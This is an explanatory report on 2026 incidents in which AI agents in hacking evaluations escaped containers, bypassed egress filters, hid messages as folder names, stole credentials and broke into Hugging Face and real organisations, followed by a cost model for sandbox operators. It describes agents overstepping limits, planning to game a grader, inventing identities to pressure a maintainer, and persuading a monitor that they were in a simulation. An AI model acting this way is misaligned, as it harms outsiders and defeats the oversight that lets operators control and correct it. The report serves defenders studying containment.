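The agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. Crowding out other users is one of the simplest forms of platform abuse, and a quota on each agent's requests might have prevented the outage. The outage drew a stronger response than the earlier alert had. On 5 July, staff found the unauthorised administrator account and the add-ons, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

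A rebuilt server was running early the next morning. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents exploited a different flaw to reach the internet through it.

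OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, a complicated server with internet access. A separate firewall that let Artifactory contact only the package registries would probably have stopped the agents' first connection, which was to a public bug-tracking page.

Later that day, agents started a new message board. This time they wrote messages as folder names, which required no more permission than installing a package. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

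Many agents went to the board because their tasks were impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. The agents had worked out how to generate correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained the answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

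METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. The break-in at Hugging Face was the same whichever explanation is right.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines around them. When the second tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's firewall blocked the connection, so the agent got around it by going through Artifactory. This indirect route didn't depend on the container escape, because agents had already reached the internet the day before.

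An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them to the message board. Early on 11 July, it used a malicious dataset to make one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its own credentials. By that afternoon, agents could run commands on such servers. Much like a sandbox operator, Hugging Face processed strangers' files on its own machines, and the boundary around that processing failed.

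In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 servers that process datasets and collected credentials for cloud accounts and for Hugging Face's messaging system and private network. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that its published software was clean.

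One agent ran code on a dataset server and obtained temporary credentials for the host, but these let it read only that host's details and the container it was in. Hugging Face's systems denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets. The company had limited some credentials well, but a single overly powerful credential on a compromised server elsewhere was enough for agents to read a secret for the tool that managed access to the clusters.

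Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which start on 9 July because they include preparations outside Hugging Face. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, an average of more than five a minute. Software that used a language model to sort security alerts helped Hugging Face notice the attack and cut the agents off by 13 July.

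When staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

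Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies connected their investigations only on 20 July, after OpenAI's agents had caused a second emergency.

### OpenAI's own cluster

ExploitGym was still running on 19 July. Agents found that the machine running Artifactory had a recently published flaw in its Linux kernel, and they adapted a public exploit to escape a container and take full control of the host. The boundary failed because the kernel was still unpatched, a familiar problem for any operator that runs containers.

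In a separate run the same day, agents using a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server, including a stolen key and code for forging administrator credentials. Anyone on the network could read that part of the server's storage. The earlier runs had ended, but the new agents used the key to gain administrator access again.

The agents' access again extended far beyond one server. They gained administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that could have exposed internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says the activity did not affect customer data or its products. METR did not examine these events, so this part of the account comes from OpenAI alone.

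The monitoring tool raised an alert early, at 12:03, but staff did not start stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours later and three minutes after an agent had solved its assigned challenge. In the meantime, the agents had begun reading the secrets by 14:43 and controlled the host by 15:59. After staff began stopping the runs, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

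### The container on Modal

The agents also used a Modal customer's sandbox, where the isolation boundary apparently held. The customer was running CyberGym, another test of models' ability to find software flaws. Arkolith's *Modal Says OpenAI Agent Used Customer Sandbox* reports that, according to Modal, the customer's public web address let anyone compile and run code in the sandbox.

OpenAI's agents first ran code in the container on the morning of 9 July and had full control inside it that evening. They used the container to pass requests to other services, open temporary tunnels and run attacks on Hugging Face. They also built shared tools so that other agents could reach the internet through it more easily. Late on 12 July, they used a stolen key to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network, and less than two hours later they were downloading source code.

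Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the company's platform and isolation "were not compromised in anyway". Modal has an interest in saying so, but METR, whose researchers read the agents' transcripts, also states that gaining access did not involve compromising Modal's infrastructure. An intruder with full control inside a container can do only what the customer could already do there.

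The incident therefore reached only one customer's sandbox on Modal, and Modal says no other customer's work was affected. The harm to Hugging Face came from platform abuse and open egress, so a stronger virtual machine would not have prevented it.

Modal says sandboxes are not open to the public by default. It advises customers to require authentication, limit who can connect and restrict outgoing traffic, but customers have to apply these precautions themselves. An operator could monitor for abuse, but CyberGym exists to run attack code, so suspicious commands there might have looked normal. Quotas would not have helped much, because the agents needed only one container. An allowlist for outgoing traffic might have helped, since CyberGym presumably had no need to contact Hugging Face's private network.

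### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required every run on its research container platform to use a microVM and at first denied them all outgoing network access. It blocked access to Artifactory, then removed it from the platform. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the internal model most responsible for the break-in.

MicroVMs should make escapes like those of 9 July harder, but removing Artifactory did more to prevent a repeat because it closed the route most agents had used. Other companies that run Artifactory also had to install fixes. Willison (2026) notes that one release listed eight flaws whose discovery JFrog credited to OpenAI.

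OpenAI is also putting two separate layers of network control around high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. If an agent escapes its sandbox and disables the first layer, the second should still stop it. High-risk runs are not allowed internet access, directly or through another service, though some may use a cached copy of online material. Other controls should stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules.

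OpenAI's new monitoring system reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause a run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI tested the system on an attack it already understood. The pausing rule may matter more, because on 27 June staff received an alert, identified the test responsible and let it continue.

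### The September pause

Two months after these emergency measures, another OpenAI agent reached the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent had to answer search questions using a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter on name lookups and used it to contact a public chatbot. This was another egress failure. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed.

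OpenAI stopped that run and, about five days later, paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

The wider pause came just after OpenAI disclosed a different kind of problem. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents searching federal websites over the summer had done things nobody asked them to do. One agent collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Others found keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. The evaluator Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI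 had also tried to hack the department's website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. An agent that already has internet access can do all of this without breaking a boundary or finding a hidden route.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's agents had to find a way onto the internet in July, but some of Anthropic's test environments were connected to it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing company that had built them. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

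In one incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude attacked the real one in four runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems. In another, Claude published a malicious package on the public Python package registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

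In all of these cases, the agents did damage through open network egress, and the isolation boundary was not a factor. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks before it contacted them.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often such agents attack outsiders. Anthropic's first search missed transcripts from other environments with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, a single run from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no others of similar severity. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, partly because the company did not know which of its test environments were connected. An operator that relies on its own network map can make the same mistake, so it needs to test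 from inside the sandbox whether forbidden connections fail.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had reason to believe that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Researchers had rerun parts of the malicious-package incident, editing the evidence to make the environment look more real. Claude Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but still carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous.

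One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that the model was in a simulation. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests. A firewall would not have depended on what the model believed or wrote, and Anthropic thinks properly isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents.

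### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. The institute was using seven models to compare two simulated networks that agents had to break into. It wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it also had the developers' filters against hacking switched off.

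According to the institute's incident report, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took such action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

These percentages are not reliable as general rates, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible without going out of bounds. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when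 they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched its maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

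The agents did all of this from inside their virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The institute discovered it on 28 July, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute now plans to add detailed network controls for these tests and monitoring that can block an action while a run is in progress.

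### How close these tests are to commercial hosting

Most customers of a sandbox provider do not remove an agent's safety filters, ask it to hack something and give it an impossible task, but the technical setup was more ordinary.

| Condition | Tests in the 2026 incidents | Rented sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filters | Reduced or switched off | Depend on the model and the customer |
| Typical task | Hacking, sometimes with no legitimate solution | Coding, data analysis, or training and testing models |
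| Sharing | Many runs by one organisation | Customers with no reason to trust each other |
| Visibility | Testers can read the agent's reasoning | The operator usually sees only activity in the sandbox |
| Internet access | Forbidden, accidental or deliberate | Often open by default |

The missing safeguards would probably have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the ExploitGym task when run with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky commands in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Anthropic's results suggest that training also helps. In a simulated version of a hacking test whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80%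 of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the OpenAI test measured maximum capability rather than normal behaviour. Because a company can benefit from announcing that its model is dangerously capable, it also advises readers to treat such claims as marketing until someone corroborates them. That advice was reasonable while OpenAI was still investigating, but Hugging Face's own logs and METR's reading of the transcripts have since corroborated the main events of the break-in.

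A commercial operator cannot assume that its tenants' agents have these safeguards. When an operator only rents out sandboxes, a tenant can run an open-weight model with no outside filter, or deliberately instruct an agent to attack someone. Even if incidents became a hundred times rarer, a platform that starts millions of sandboxes a day may still see them regularly.

The May messages may be more relevant to commercial hosting than the hacking tests that followed. They began when agents in ordinary training runs could not open a document or find a file. Such training is already a large part of Daytona's business, and tasks with broken links or missing files are common in any large collection. If agents on such a platform share a writable package server, they can find each other the same way, even if they belong to different customers.

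Operators would also find it harder to work out what had happened. OpenAI and METR could read the agents' reasoning, but METR had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to get through it in six days. A company in Modal's position could have examined the container's processes and network connections, but not the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

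## How do the three factors combine into total risk?

Better isolation, tighter network rules and stricter account checks all cost money, so an operator needs to estimate how much harm each would prevent. A simple model adds up the harm from two routes. A misbehaving session can do damage from inside its sandbox with the computing power and network access it already has, or it can escape and damage whatever is in the blast radius. A session misbehaves if it does something the operator would want to stop, whatever the cause.

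### The model

Harm without an escape = sessions × share that misbehave × harm each can do from inside

Harm through escapes = sessions × share that misbehave × chance of escape × harm per escape

Adding the two gives:

Total harm = sessions × share that misbehave × (harm from inside + chance of escape × harm per escape)

The share of agents that misbehave multiplies everything else, so halving it halves the total risk. The two routes inside the brackets are added together, so reducing the risk from one doesn't reduce the risk from the other. If escape were impossible, the second route would contribute nothing, but the operator would still face the mining, spam, stolen source code and attacks on outsiders that need no escape.

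The quality of the isolation boundary determines how likely an agent is to escape, and the blast radius determines how much harm each escape does. Network egress mainly determines how much harm agents can do without escaping, but open web access also raises the share of agents that misbehave. Of the platform abuse controls, account checks reduce that share, and quotas reduce the harm agents can do without escaping.

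Suppose a platform runs 1,000,000 sessions a day and 1 in 1,000 misbehaves, or 365,000 a year. If each misbehaving session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping, the operator should expect 3.65 escapes a year. The chance of no escapes in a year is 0.99999^365000, or about 2.6%, so the chance of at least one is about 97%. If the boundary were 100 times as hard to break, each misbehaving session would have a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping. The operator should then expect 0.0365 escapes a year, with about a 3.6% chance of at least one.

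Nobody has published the chance that a misbehaving session escapes on a commercial platform, which depends on how often agents try and how often they succeed, as well as on the boundary. If 1 in 1,000 misbehaving sessions tries to escape, 1% of hosts have a usable weakness, and the agent exploits it 84% of the time, as Claude Mythos Preview did with planted flaws, about 1 in 119,000 misbehaving sessions would escape. If a new model tried ten times as often, it would cancel out a tenfold improvement in the boundary.

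Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose 990 of each day's 1,000 misbehaving sessions come from careless agents that never try to escape, and the other 10 come from skilled attackers who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping. The average chance is still 1 in 100,000. But a control that stopped every careless agent and no skilled attacker would cut the misbehaving share by 99% without preventing any escapes.

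### Four platforms compared

Comparing platforms requires a dollar cost for each kind of harm. Assume that a misbehaving session does $10 of damage from inside the isolation boundary if egress is open and $1 if the operator restricts it, and that every escape costs $1 million. The weak boundary below fails for 1 in 100,000 misbehaving sessions and the strong one for 1 in 10 million.

| Platform | Yearly harm without an escape | Yearly harm through escapes | Total |
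|---|---|---|---|
| Weak boundary, open egress | $3,650,000 | $3,650,000 | $7,300,000 |
| Weak boundary, restricted egress | $365,000 | $3,650,000 | $4,015,000 |
| Strong boundary, open egress | $3,650,000 | $36,500 | $3,686,500 |
| Strong boundary, restricted egress | $365,000 | $36,500 | $401,500 |

Either improvement alone removes about half of the harm, and the two together remove almost 95%. Once an operator has fixed one route, nearly all the remaining harm comes through the other. On the platform with a strong boundary and open egress, making the boundary perfect would save only another $36,500, or 1% of the total.

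The table looks balanced because the assumed prices make the two routes equal at the start, since $10 is 1/100,000 of $1 million. If an escape cost $20 million, the first platform would lose $76.65 million a year. The strong boundary would then save about $72 million and restricted egress only about $3.3 million. An operator therefore needs at least a rough idea of how the harm from inside compares with the chance of escape times the harm per escape.

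Restricting egress could reduce risk more than the table shows. Fewer agents might encounter planted instructions, so fewer might misbehave. If that halved the share that misbehave, the platform with a weak boundary would have half as many escapes with the same boundary, and its total would fall from about $4 million to $2 million.

Agents are also likely to do more harm without escaping as customers give them more access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that its developers now routinely grant that access. If the damage per misbehaving session rose from $10 to $100, a platform with a strong boundary and open egress would lose about $36.5 million a year, almost all of it from agents that never escaped.

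### One flaw, many escapes

The 97% figure assumes that escapes in different sessions are independent. But a flaw in shared software works for everyone who knows about it until the operator installs a fix. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each year of obtaining such a flaw, and that when they do, they escape 73 times before the fix. The average is still 3.65 escapes a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year falls from 97% to 5%.

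A clean record is weaker evidence of a strong boundary when escapes come in clusters. If escapes were independent and happened 3.65 times a year on average, the chance of three years without one would be about 1 in 57,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. If escapes come in clusters of 73 at the same average rate, the chance of three clean years is 86%.

The bad year is also worse than 73 separate accidents, because the escapes happen close together. If they land at random across a platform's 40 cells, they will reach about 34 of them. Dividing a platform into cells limits the damage from one escape much better than the damage from a flaw that every cell shares. The same staff also have to investigate every affected cell at once.

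Agents can create clusters of escapes themselves by sharing what they find, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server. Suppose the first agent to get through a strong boundary leaves instructions that ten others use successfully. The chance of at least one escape in a year stays at 3.6%, but the expected number of escapes rises from 0.0365 to about 0.4. Separate storage for each tenant would confine the cluster to one tenant's agents.

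A fast response helps more when escapes come in clusters. If the 73 escapes were spread evenly over the 30 days before a fix, an operator that patched within two days would have about five escapes, and its yearly average would fall from 3.65 to 0.24. Early warning may come only from comparing many sessions. *17,600 Actions*, an article by Docker, which sells agent sandboxes, advises operators to connect activity across runs, because thousands of individually plausible actions can hide an agent that has strayed from its task. It also recommends containing such an agent at machine speed.

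### Layers that fail together

An operator might calculate the 1 in 10 million figure by multiplying two layers. For example, 1 in 1,000 misbehaving sessions gets through the first, and 1 in 10,000 of those gets through the second. Now suppose that 1% of the breaks in the first layer also defeat the second, because both depend on the same kernel. The chance of escape becomes:

1/1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/10,000) = about 1 in 99,000

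The expected number of escapes rises from 0.0365 to 3.7 a year, so the platform with the strong boundary is no better than the one with the weak boundary. Almost all the escapes now come from shared flaws, so halving the number of those flaws would almost halve the escapes.

A credential that several cells accept similarly enlarges the blast radius. A shared service can connect the two routes to harm. For example, if a host enforces the network rules for its own sandboxes, an agent that escapes to the host can also bypass the egress limits, unless a separate firewall enforces the same limits.

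Network rules can also share a weakness without sharing any software. Alderson's *AI safety vs security* describes another OpenAI sandbox whose agents reached the internet. The sandbox blocked the type of web request that programs normally use to upload data, and it allowed connections to Microsoft's cloud storage domain. The agents could put data into other types of request. They could also give the filter a made-up name in the permitted domain and send the connection elsewhere, because the filter never checked where the name led. Both rules relied on information that the agents controlled, so the second rule added little protection.

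### Attackers who change route

The model uses separate numbers for the harm done from inside the boundary and the chance of escape, but a hostile customer chooses whether to work from inside or try to escape. On the weak platform, each of the 10 skilled attackers a day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and causing $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $1,000 per session. A boundary 100 times as strong reduces that to $10.

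Some of these attackers would probably give up on escaping and use the open network against outsiders. If each of their 3,650 sessions a year did an extra $200 of harm, that would add $730,000 and raise the total for the platform with a strong boundary and open egress from $3.7 million to $4.4 million. The operator would lose about a fifth of what the better boundary had saved. An agent that oversteps by accident may also try another route, since some agents keep looking for one after being blocked.

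Attackers can also avoid the sandbox. If there is a 5% yearly chance that someone signs in to the control plane with a stolen password and does $20 million of damage, this adds $1 million to the expected harm on every platform in the table. For the platform with a strong boundary and restricted egress, that is about two and a half times the expected harm from both sandbox routes combined. The two-route model is useful for comparing sandbox controls, but an operator that used it to set a whole security budget would leave out the risk of stolen passwords.

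### Can sandboxing contain capable agents?

Security experts disagree about how well operators can keep escapes rare as agents improve, and about how much doing so would help. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) mainly tries to weigh other people's arguments.

The main evidence that boundaries will fail is the virtual machine escapes in Dinaburg's experiment. A useful virtual machine has to share things like files, a screen and usually a network connection with its host, and an agent can attack the code behind each of them. A capable agent can search that code for many hours, abandoning approaches that fail and returning to earlier ones. Dinaburg therefore recommends treating such agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled attacker who keeps trying over a long period. Schneier, a security expert,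 also said that using a virtual machine to contain an agent "won't work".

In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that agents could spread an attack even if none of them ever escaped. OpenAI's agents left instructions for each other on the package server, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Agents belonging to different people could pass on hostile instructions in the same way through email, Slack and shared documents, creating a worm, an attack that copies itself from one system to the next.

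The Morris worm of 1988 infected some 6,000 machines within hours, about 10% of the internet at the time, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. Its creator had only wanted to measure the size of the network. According to Green, OpenAI researchers have found that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but nobody had seen such an attack in real use by the end of September.

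In the model, a worm would raise the share of sessions that misbehave. If each hijacked agent hijacks 0.5 others on average, each original case leads to a total of 2 cases, counting itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 1 or more the number of cases keeps growing until someone intervenes or no agents are left to hijack. If the misbehaving share rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the total harm would be ten times as large on all four platforms. A stronger boundary would not slow the spread, because the messages travel through services the agents are supposed to use.

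An agent can also misuse access it legitimately has. CoSAI, an AI security industry group, describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which function it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. Sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a booking system, but a separate control has to determine what it may do there. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, says sandboxing limits what a compromised agent can touch outside its approved scope, but describes even that guarantee as weak because agents have escaped.

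Defenders of sandboxing reply that the failures of 2026 came from bad sandboxes. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable hacking tools could have carried out this kind of escape in most networks. He thinks the incident surprised people only because they assumed that OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". Joshua Saxe, a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, agrees in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that basic, known practices would have prevented the incidents.

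The defenders' best argument is that a sandbox doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Brooker (2026), written by one of Firecracker's designers, recommends putting agents in a box, which it defines as "a strong, deterministic, exact, layer of control outside the agent". Careful prompting and training help by influencing what an agent tries to do, but they don't limit its actions as the box does.

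Alderson makes a similar distinction between safeguards that usually work and controls that work every time, and points out that nobody would accept a software fix that worked only 99.99% of the time. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts hijacked Claude Opus 5 about 2% of the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 1 in 740 chance of success. At that rate, a platform where agents met 10,000 planted instructions a day would have 13 or 14 hijacked sessions daily.

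That comparison undervalues model safeguards somewhat. A safeguard that stops 90% of misbehaviour cuts both routes to harm by 90%, while even a perfect boundary removes only one of them. But a determined attacker can retry against an imperfect safeguard until it fails. Willison describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's auto mode, which screens the agent's actions. Rehberger reported that the attack worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their egress, monitoring them and keeping credentials away from them, and Willison endorses this advice.

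Dinaburg's results also lend some support to the defenders. The agent found a serious flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it because the virtual machine ran without a display. It also failed to escape from Firecracker in the time available. A small boundary has less code and therefore a limited number of flaws, and its developers can use the same models to find them first. Saxe says defenders have already used AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers still rely mostly on known flaws and on deceiving people. But developers keep adding and changing code, and patches are still delayed.

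The July incident fits Ptacek's and Saxe's explanation well, because competent operators know how to avoid both a shared writable server and an unpatched kernel. It is weaker evidence about the future. Saxe expects today's methods to be inadequate within a year, because training runs are growing, models are improving, and developers want tasks to resemble real work. Small boundaries can keep up only if developers remove flaws faster than agents find them. One unsuccessful attack on Firecracker and a later, successful human attack through KVM are too little evidence to tell whether developers can do that.

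Better isolation boundaries do not address Green's argument about messages, but Brooker's broader idea of a box partly does. That box also controls which tools an agent may use and what it may do with them, so an exact rule could limit an agent's email to three named colleagues. But no exact rule can determine whether the text of an email will hijack a colleague's agent. An operator could remove the risk by forbidding email, but the agent would then be useless to a customer who bought it to handle email. This part of the dispute is therefore mostly about how much usefulness customers will give up to reduce the risk.

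### Which control to buy first

Operators with different customers should spend their first dollar differently. The table applies the model to three invented ones.

| | Free public code runner | Paid service for companies | Laboratory testing cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that misbehave | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Misbehaving sessions a year | 3,650,000 | 7,300 | 36,500 |
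| Harm from inside, per misbehaving session | $2 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Chance of escape, per misbehaving session | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm per escape | $100,000 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Yearly harm without an escape | $7.3 million | $1.46 million | $36.5 million |
| Yearly harm through escapes | $365,000 | $7.3 million | $36.5 million |

**The free code runner** attracts many people who want free computing, but its users mostly run short programs and leave little worth stealing. The service should start by turning off network access and capping each program's running time and processor use. If these limits cut the harm from inside by 90%, they would save $6.6 million a year, while a boundary ten times as strong would save about $330,000. Honest users would lose little, because a program that sorts a list or tests a function rarely needs the internet. Account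 checks should come next, since they reduce both kinds of harm but drive away some of the people the service is meant for.

These figures depend on keeping the free service apart from anything valuable. If it shared hosts with a company's paying customers and each escape cost $100 million, the same 3.65 escapes a year would cost $365 million. An operator with both free and paid tiers should therefore give the free tier its own hosts and credentials before considering anything else in the table.

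**The paid service for companies** has few hostile customers, and most of its trouble comes from hijacked or mistaken agents. Its hosts hold many companies' code and keys, so it should first reduce the blast radius by giving customers separate hosts, or at least separate virtual machines, and by limiting what each host's credentials can access. Cutting the harm per escape by 90% would save $6.6 million a year, while cutting the harm from inside by 90% would save $1.3 million.

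A boundary ten times as strong would, in theory, save the same $6.6 million. But that saving could disappear if the new layer shares a flaw with the old one. Separate hosts help no matter which flaw the intruder used, and narrow credentials also limit some attacks that don't begin in a sandbox.

The order changes if the boundary is already good. The two routes cause equal harm on average when the chance of escape is 1 in 500,000 ($200 divided by $100 million). Below that, the service would save more by adding a credential broker and allowlists for each customer. It might still choose to reduce the blast radius first, because a single $100 million loss could put it out of business, which a long-run average does not reflect.

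**The laboratory** runs far fewer sessions, but it asks capable agents to hack systems, often with their safety filters off. Even a perfect boundary would leave $36.5 million a year in harm that agents do from inside it. The laboratory should first move these tests to a cluster with no route to the internet. The cluster should have the necessary packages preloaded and a firewall that agents cannot reach even from the host.

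Cutting the internet connection reduces the harm by both routes. If it lowered the harm agents do from inside the boundary to $10 per misbehaving session, and 90% of the harm from an escape fell on outsiders the agents could no longer reach, the total would fall from $73 million to about $4 million. A boundary ten times as strong would reduce the total only to about $40 million. Alderson considers isolated clusters the obvious lesson of the 2026 incidents, and quotes Anthropic as saying it is now setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

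Some tests need internet access to serve their purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute's did. A laboratory running such tests needs the detailed network rules and blocking monitors that the institute now plans, and it should expect some harm to get through. It also needs someone on duty with the authority and instructions to stop a run, so that correct alerts are acted on, which did not happen at OpenAI on 27 June. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar problem, with reviewers sometimes dismissing correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A rule to pause by default, like the one OpenAI has since adopted, reduces this risk, and a false alarm then only wastes some computing time and delays a result.
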